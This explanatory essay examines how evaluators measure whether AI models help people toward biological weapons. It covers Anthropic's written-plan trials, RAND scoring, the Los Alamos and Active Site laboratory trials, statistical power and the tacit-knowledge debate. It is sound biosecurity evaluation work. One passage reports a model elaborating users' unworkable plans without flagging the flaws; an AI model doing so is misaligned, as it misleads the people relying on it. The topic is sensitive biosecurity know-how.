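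Such a question tests more than recall but less than execution, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a student measuring food dye finds that the readings flatten out for the strongest solutions. A written question describes this and asks which explanations are possible. Memorizing the instructions for the exercise wouldn't be enough to answer it. The student has to know that an instrument may stop responding accurately when very little light gets through, and see that this fits the readings.

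But the person who wrote the question has already selected the relevant details. In the laboratory, the student would have to notice the flattening, realize that it mattered and work out which details to report to a chatbot. After getting the right answer, the student would still have to dilute the solutions accurately and measure them again.

Ordinary benchmarks also can't show whether a model would reveal a danger that nobody has yet published. Kevin Esvelt tried to test this in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), a small study using a biological threat that was not yet public when the models were trained. Biologists with graduate training, who didn't know about the threat, tried to predict its consequences using either a model or web search alone. Those with the model did slightly but not significantly worse, and the model's false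 statements misled some of them.

### Sixty-one points and four fatal errors

Anthropic has run its own planning trials since early 2025. In the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

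In later trials, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, ten people with the model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group of eleven.

Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards, so refusals didn't affect the result. Graders marked the procedures out of 96 points. They also checked 18 places where a mistake would be a "critical failure", meaning it alone would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve biologists with Mythos Preview averaged about 61 points (64%), compared with about 36 (37%) for six biologists who had only the internet. Anthropic reports that this 1.7-fold difference was statistically significant.

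*Section 2*, an online summary of this part of the system card, gives the control score as 0.27, based on the chart, perhaps because the chart also includes the earlier control group from the Opus 4.5 trial. That score would make the ratio 2.4. A single unusual participant can also shift the result in a group of six. If one of the internet-only biologists had scored 0.30 higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.05.

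The critical failures give a less alarming picture.

| Who wrote the procedure | People or runs | Time allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | – | 4.0 |

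No participant wrote a procedure that would have worked. The biologists with Mythos Preview earned nearly two thirds of the points, but even their best procedure had two critical failures.

The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also suggest that these trials are noisy. Opus 4.6's users made more critical mistakes, but they may have been at a disadvantage because they had three days instead of four. Differences between the participants could also explain a gap of one failure. The difference of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more convincing because those two groups had the same time limit.

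Working alone, Mythos Preview again did about as well as the biologists who used it. All five of its procedures scored at or above the middle of the range for those biologists. Either the biologists added little, or they fixed some mistakes and introduced others.

Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures. At that level, a typical procedure would still fail. If each of the 18 places has the same independent chance of a mistake, an average of 4.3 means that a procedure has less than a 1% chance of having no mistakes, and an average of 1.8 means about a 15% chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because someone who misunderstands one step is likely to get related steps wrong, so a few procedures may be much better than the average suggests. Evaluators should therefore report how many procedures had no critical failures as well as the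 average. With Mythos Preview, all twelve procedures had at least one critical failure, but the true rate of procedures without any could still be as high as about 22%.

### How to score a plan with one bad part

RAND tried to deal with fatal flaws differently. Mouton and colleagues scored each plan by the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product) instead of adding them. A low rating on one part therefore lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. In the table, the first two plans come from the same RAND scenario, and the other two are invented.

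| Plan | Biology | Operations | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team with only the internet | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.57 |
| Team with a model | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.88 | 2.37 |
| Invented plan A | 1 | 9 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Invented plan B | 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.83 |

The team with the model wrote a better operational plan than the internet-only team, but its biology was so weak that it scored more than a point lower overall.

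The geometric mean still penalizes a hopeless part too little. On RAND's scale, a rating of 1 means that the flaws make the plan completely unworkable. In the invented example, plan A can't succeed because its biology is unworkable, yet it scores higher than plan B, which has a very small chance of success. One hopeless part would reduce the whole score to zero only if the lowest possible rating were zero.

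OpenAI's graders applied a stricter rule within each task. A participant who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This rule better reflects how procedures fail in practice, but it can hide progress. Someone who gets nine of ten steps right may score very little if the missed step comes first, and a small improvement in the model could then make the score jump. Scoring each step separately shows gradual improvement better, so an evaluator who wants early warning needs those scores as well as a count of fatal errors.

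An error that would be fatal in a written plan isn't always fatal in a laboratory, where a person can tell the model what went wrong, ask for help and try again. A written trial ends when the participant hands in the plan. But people also make mistakes in the laboratory that no plan contains, and Anthropic stresses that carrying out the procedure in its trial would be difficult even for experts with perfect written instructions. A plan's score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what its author could do.

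Models may also be worse at rejecting bad plans than at improving good ones. In another trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological threat. Graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's idea without pointing out that it couldn't work. A more detailed version of a bad idea can earn extra points for completeness, and its author may then spend months on it.

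### The models of late 2026

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic described its judgement about biological risk as much less clear than before, and said that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model remained below the threshold for new ones.

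MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion depended mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The testers found its strategic judgement, its ideas and the reliability of its technical advice lacking. Such tests are a reasonable response to benchmarks that have become too easy for models, but they rely on people's opinions of the model's answers. A tester who finds an idea unoriginal can't say how many biologists with only the internet would have thought of it.

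Anthropic released the next version on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. A trial of the underlying model without safeguards would therefore be better evidence of what approved Mythos users could do than of what the public could do with Fable.

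## Trials in real laboratories

Written tests don't measure hands-on work. Measuring uplift in that work requires a laboratory, safety staff, a harmless proxy task and volunteers who can spare days or weeks, which is why few teams have tried. The two best-documented trials both tested novices, ten in one and 153 in the other.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

In the pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet but not AI, and the other five could use both the internet and o1, an OpenAI model. The work took three days, and each day's task depended on the one before. Everyone had two attempts. The researchers then tested the finished samples for the protein.

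| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 | Chance of a result at least this good for o1 if it made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 50% |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often random assignment alone would put that many of the successes in one group. With five people in each group, the pilot could have detected only a very large effect, because the model group would have needed a lead of four successes, such as 5 to 1, to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

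Expert help also made the comparison harder to interpret. When participants got stuck, a specialist offered help, such as with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers watch more people try the later steps, but it meant the internet-only group was no longer relying on the internet alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, since most of the people without AI finished it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the internet-only group can complete, because a model can't improve much on a high success rate. But if a task is so hard that people with the model fail too, the trial again shows no uplift, even if the model helped them make progress.

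They also argue that formal significance tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where participants go wrong. In an earlier set-up at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which often instructed them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Close observation revealed this error, which a success rate would not have shown.

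But differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and keep testing for an effect. Companies have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can't work out from a list of observed mistakes how many more novices succeed because of the model.

### 153 novices for eight weeks

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. The tasks were separate exercises with low-risk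 materials, so nobody carried out the whole process.

No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were therefore closer to OpenAI's "novice" with a basic technical background than to a member of the general public.

All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked chatbots, AI answers in search results, email and messaging. These participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 later admitted using AI occasionally,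 and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out which equipment to use and pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. Participants had pseudonyms, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The team had registered its main outcome in advance. After the trial, it lowered the pass mark for virus production fivefold to match what its own staff could achieve. The people analysing the data did not yet know who was in which group.

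The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues' one-sided test of whether the models helped was far from significant (P = 0.759).

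This doesn't show that uplift was zero. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts the success rate by three quarters and with one that multiplies it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that when only about 6% of people succeed, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer person without one, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

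The trial had too few successes because the tasks were harder for novices than anyone had expected.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 points |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. Under the planning assumptions, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power. At the internet-only group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. With five successes in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to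 be significant.

Larger groups would help, but the size needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would need about 1,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

The result is more informative in percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain the forecasters had predicted. The interval also excludes the 10-point gain that Righetti assumed for science and engineering graduates when estimating the risk of an epidemic.

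Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could complete three tasks in 156 hours of laboratory time using mid-2025 models. Their result supports the claim that those models didn't make success common. It provides little evidence about someone who keeps trying for a year, and because the laboratory was already fully equipped, it provides none about whether a model could help someone set one up.

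### Cell culture and the steps along the way

On the separate tasks, the group with models did better in four out of five.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

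The best evidence of uplift is in cell culture, where the gain was 13.6 percentage points and narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). However, people making progress may be more likely to keep attending, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one P-value of 0.059 or lower.

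Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture earlier. Half of them had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet-only group, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. On average, the model group was about six days faster (P = 0.02). That average treats people who never succeeded as if they had taken the full 53 days, so it partly reflects the model group's higher success rate and isn't entirely separate evidence.

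Because the estimates for single tasks were so uncertain, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effects are given the data and some starting assumptions. The model uses data from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of being in that range and about an 85% chance of being above 1. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

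The upper limit of 2.62 is also not a limit on uplift for a whole project. If a model made people 1.42 times as likely to pass each of three successive tasks, they would be almost 2.9 times as likely to pass all three. The estimate for the core tasks in this trial was lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

People who fail at a task may still get most of the way through it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more participants with models than without reached the step. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. An analysis that allowed for this compared the furthest step each person reached. It found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that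 models helped people get further.

So the models probably helped novices start and make progress, even though few finished. This help matters more for a persistent attacker than for someone who gives up after eight weeks, because someone who has reached the later steps has fewer left to learn.

How participants used the models gives some idea of what held them back. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work to one. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

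### Twelve out of 56, or 12 out of 29

Molecular cloning was the one task where the model group did slightly worse. Participants first had to choose the materials and the method of combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the hands-on work. A model should have been able to help with that decision, so Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, checked the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how often the decision had gone wrong.

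| Participants with models | Number |
| --- | --- |
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right selection | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 requests as correct. But some people had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

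The change affects the explanation of the low success rate. If 56 people had the right materials, 44 of them failed afterwards and 12 (21%) succeeded, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. On the new count, 31 people had already made a choice that couldn't work. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 17 failed and 12 (41%) succeeded. Nearly two thirds of the failures among people who requested materials therefore involved a wrong decision that better advice might have prevented.

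Lack of hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the 29 failed. The 41% success rate may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The rate is also uncertain because only 29 people were involved, and its 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 60%.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, a gain of 14 points. This estimate of what better advice could have done is optimistic, but it shows that the trial's cloning result depended heavily on how good the models were at one decision.

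Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes 2025 models had made. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better, which matters because a beginner often doesn't know which details to include. A new trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but these findings can't show how much, because a person still has to recognize good advice, follow it and do the work.

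The counts also cover only participants who had access to models. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the looser definition of a correct request. A recount of both groups' notebooks would show whether the models led people to better or worse choices than an internet search did.

### What a trial costs, and how long it stays current

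Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew lessons from it in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. That was not unusually expensive, since two well-known sets of biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Righetti sees the shortage of people who can run such studies as a bigger barrier than money.

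Speed is a bigger problem, because companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they had little time to use either. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

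Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. Companies would keep using the quicker tests for each release and tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial showed they were too weak. As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if the company can still change its decision. It can't once people have downloaded the model, and even when it can, the delay may be too dangerous if the possible harm is great enough.

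More frequent trials wouldn't solve the problem of low statistical power. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 500 participants, which would cost about $6 million at the same cost per person, although the real cost would be lower because many expenses are fixed. When the outcome is simply success or failure, tasks that about half of people complete give more information for the money, but they resemble the hardest parts of a dangerous project less closely.

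Righetti also wants trials that test whether AI helps teams of experts develop new threats, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and judging original research is harder than checking whether someone has completed a known procedure. Neither the Los Alamos pilot nor the Active Site trial tested this kind of help.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that novices in its own laboratory studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The institute didn't give the number of participants, their success rates or the results of a comparison group. Without those, the finding doesn't measure uplift, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded without any model.

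The link between heavier use and success does not show that the model caused the success, since people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about. At Active Site, heavier use did not significantly predict success in cell culture, but the estimate was too uncertain to contradict the institute's finding.

The institute has also commissioned a randomized trial in computer security, similar in scale to Active Site's. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, with or without AI, between September 2025 and January 2026. Such trials don't need a biology laboratory, but they can't measure how well people would work in one.

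Another way to keep up with new models is to compare them directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a piece of AI training software. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Measuring how much each person improved the software gives more information than recording only whether they passed.

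The same design could work in a laboratory, but without an internet-only group it would show only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. Researchers could reuse Active Site's tasks and compare new participants with its internet-only group from 2025. That would save the cost of a new comparison group, but they could not be sure that a higher success rate came from the model, because the new participants might be better at laboratory work.

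## What published instructions leave out

Most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed its core tasks despite having full internet access. Trained scientists have trouble with published methods too. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Its staff read each paper and its supplementary files closely and tried to write complete instructions for repeating each experiment. Errington, Denis and colleagues report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the staff could not complete the instructions for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for more information.

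| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few points | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

One paper in the "few" group left out product numbers, the cell density at one stage and some instrument settings. A paper in the "extreme" group also left out which days the researchers took measurements and how they calculated their reported ratios.

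The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or never replied for 32%. The team often needed materials as well as explanations. For 136 experiments, it had to ask for something that no company or public collection supplied, such as a cell line. The authors were willing to share it for 94 of these. For the other 42, the team was in much the same position as the rose breeders in LeGrice, who had a description but no plant.

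Outside experts reviewed the protocols before laboratory work began, but 67% of the reviewed protocols still needed changes during the work. The team could make only 41% of those changes. It completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

Published science can still be useful to its readers despite the zero. The team wanted to repeat each experiment faithfully so that a different result would mean something, and a missing product number is a real gap for that purpose. Someone who only wants a procedure to work can try another product. In one case, the team filled the gaps with its own laboratory's standard approach, as patent law expects a skilled reader to do. Research papers also have word limits and exist mainly to report findings, so a textbook or published protocol may give much better instructions.

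The 67% figure is better evidence that written instructions have limits, because most of the instructions still needed changes when another laboratory used them, even after many authors had supplied missing details and reviewers had looked for mistakes. A beginner would have more gaps to fill than these professionals did, and would be less likely to notice them.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

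Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" formulated explicitly. Much of the argument about AI and biology is over whether this knowledge simply hasn't been written down or can't be. A model might supply the first kind, but a text-based model can't supply the second.

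The food dye exercise from earlier has harmless examples of each kind. Some knowledge is unwritten because nobody has noticed it. A technician might always prepare the solutions before lunch and measure them afterwards, by which time they have warmed up. A student who measured them straight from the fridge would get odd readings because the cold containers fog up, and the technician might have no idea why.

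Other knowledge could easily be written down. The technician holds each container by its frosted sides, because fingerprints on the clear sides block light, and would explain this if the student asked. Jia, Bostock and Mak call this "weak" tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio. They also use the term for advice that is in print but hard to find.

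Physical skills, such as releasing a pipette's plunger at a steady speed, come from practice. A person can read a good description of the movement and still do it badly.

A team can also know a method that none of its members knows in full. One person makes the solutions, another knows how the instrument drifts during the day, and a third remembers which bottle of dye was faulty. If they take jobs in different places, each leaves with only part of the method.

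Even knowledge that people could put into words may pass only in person, because direct contact helps them identify what they need to tell each other. Philip Egert explains this point, originally made by the sociologist Harry Collins, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a 2016 discussion by Eden, Egert and colleagues of biological weapons research. For example, a technician might not think to mention fingerprints until a student picks up a container the wrong way.

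### Evidence from weapons programmes

Sociologists and historians have used tacit knowledge to explain why weapons are hard to copy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Anyone who started again would have to rediscover some of what the designers had known.

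The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the design work to be simple. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes groups that had the documents and still struggled. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed. However, its designers were trying something new, so the failures may have been due as much to untested designs as to missing know-how. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result.

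Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made a similar case about biological weapons, based partly on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Her 2012 article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that organization, management and the spread of know-how also limit small programmes, and that secrecy makes this worse by keeping people from sharing what they learn. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes Soviet factories that received samples and extensive instructions but couldn't make the product until the product's designers came to work alongside their staff. One transfer took five years, partly because the factory had to adapt the procedure to its own equipment and surroundings.

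The scholar Kathleen Vogel has criticized analysts for focusing on technical factors and neglecting the social conditions people need to make use of them. Egert supports this view with a disputed virology study described in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book. The study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but filled eight pages in the journal *Science*. This contrast is less impressive than it sounds, because readers can skip many of the dead ends that the first team hit while finding out what works.

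Two other reviewers in the roundtable raised a more serious problem. Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defined success, so readers couldn't tell whether the barriers it described would prevent all such weapons or only the ones that armies want. Alexander Montgomery wondered how the Soviet programme had produced anything useful if it had so many handicaps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a working weapon is one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, both the Soviet and the American programmes succeeded. She added that some Soviet directors had found ways around the obstacles, but the programme's fragmentation kept their methods from spreading.

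This history is good evidence that documents alone don't transfer a complicated technology quickly, but it is less informative about a small group today. State programmes had far more money and staff, but they were also trying to do more, and they worked before many laboratory techniques became routine.

### The case for a lower barrier

Techniques do get easier. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a common method of copying DNA. At first, a laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and users only need to learn to operate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "de-skilling" narrative for the expectation that technology will keep removing the need for expertise in this way. She objects that every new biological technology since the 1980s has prompted the same prediction, and that improving one stage doesn't help people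 fit all the stages together.

Brent and McKelvey want safety assessments to stop treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, explains their reasoning. They define tacit knowledge as relevant know-how that people can't easily articulate, so anything someone puts into words is no longer tacit. They divide the know-how behind a technical project into smaller capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and argue that a language model can give guidance on these in words.

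Their evidence includes the history of an attacker without scientific training who learned difficult chemistry from online sources, and a review of earlier efforts to document biological procedures. It also includes conversations in which, by their account, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a dangerous biological task. An earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), also criticizes benchmarks for overlooking how much models could help people who already have skills.

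This argument depends heavily on how tacit knowledge is defined. If describable knowledge doesn't count as tacit, Brent and McKelvey can show that much useful knowledge is describable without showing that the remainder is small. The conversations have the same limitation as other written tests.

The attacker's history shows that an untrained person can succeed, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. According to the commentary, the attacker's notes focus on practical choices and repeated troubleshooting, so written instructions hadn't been enough. The attacker learned the rest alone, through practice. This is evidence that such knowledge doesn't always require a teacher, and it fits the idea that texts leave a lot out.

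Jia and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge exists but object to treating it as a single barrier. They estimate how long different skills take to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
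| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only foundational skills, so a person's lack of laboratory experience offers little protection. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. They concede that expert judgement is a real barrier, since it often requires years of practice and access to mentors.

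The degrees show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they aren't evidence of what someone could learn from text, because most of those students had teachers, equipment and classmates to copy. Active Site's novices had no teacher for their tasks, and their results fit the table fairly well. Most mastered pipetting within eight weeks, but few completed the cloning task.

The cancer project also makes it harder to separate basic skills from advanced ones. Jia and colleagues put adapting a procedure at months to years, and two thirds of the project's protocols needed some adaptation. If that is typical, the skills in the first three rows may not be enough for a beginner. Routine procedures probably need less adaptation than the project's research experiments, but nobody has counted how many need it.

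### Can a model fill the gap?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as techniques and laboratory tips that people could readily put into words. These are only one kind of tacit knowledge. A project also needs physical skills, shared knowledge within a team and an organization that lets people learn. She adds that step-by-step help from a model is still just text. Users who don't know the field can't tell when the help is wrong, and they have to adapt even correct instructions to their own workplace.

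Bad advice was a problem in the Active Site trial. But this also counts against her argument, because many of the wrong choices Rodriguez and colleagues identified did not involve physical skill, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

People who have worked in laboratories disagree about how much hands-on skill the work requires. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced, and writes that students may need more than 50 attempts to pipette properly. In the comments, a reader who had worked with DNA called this a slight exaggeration, because basic coordination and knowing how to use a pipette are enough for most solutions. The reader added that introductory chemistry courses teach some of the checks that Olvera presents as expert judgement. Neither gives data, and both could be right about different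 procedures.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about how much of it a dangerous project requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind a complete weapons programme with many stages, and Jia and colleagues the simplest route to serious harm.

A model learns mostly from text, but it can fill some of the gaps that a published paper leaves. It can combine a remark in an old thesis with a troubleshooting page that the user would never have found, and it can respond when the user reports a strange result. Its help resembles a reply from the original author, which the cancer project often couldn't get, except that the model wasn't there for the experiment and may guess. Models' high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that they already have much of the troubleshooting knowledge that experts could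 put into words.

AI models are much less likely to have knowledge that nobody has noticed or that exists only within a team. Physical skill falls in between. A model can't practise for the user, but it may be able to point out a mistake in a photograph or video. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge, expects interactive training, standardization and automation to matter more than a chatbot that prints instructions. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts interviewed for Olvera's article thought general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Today's automated laboratories still need experts to calibrate them for each new kind of work.

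### More missing, more room for uplift

The more a public text leaves out, the weaker the claim that publishing it already enabled people to act on it. These gaps leave room for a model to help, but only if the model can supply what is missing.

Suppose that 5% of the people who understand a set of instructions can carry them out. In one version of the task, the instructions omit some advice that only 25% of people work out for themselves, and 20% of those have the necessary manual skill (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). A model that gives everyone the advice raises success from 5% to 20%, a risk ratio of 4. In another version, 80% work out the advice and only 6.25% of those have the skill. The same model then raises success from 5% to 6.25%, a risk ratio of 1.25. The internet-only group does equally badly in both versions, so its success rate can't show how much a model could add. (The example assumes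 that people who need the advice are as skilled with their hands as people who don't.)

Evaluators could estimate how much of an expert's help can be given in words, and how much depends on being there, by adding two groups to a laboratory trial. Novices in one group could telephone an expert, who would hear their descriptions but not see their work. Novices in the other would have the expert beside them at the bench. If 5% succeeded with the internet alone, 20% with the telephone and 50% with the expert present, spoken advice would add 15 percentage points and the expert's presence another 30. A text-based model as good as the expert would then add about 15 points, and might add more if participants consulted it more often than they would telephone a person.

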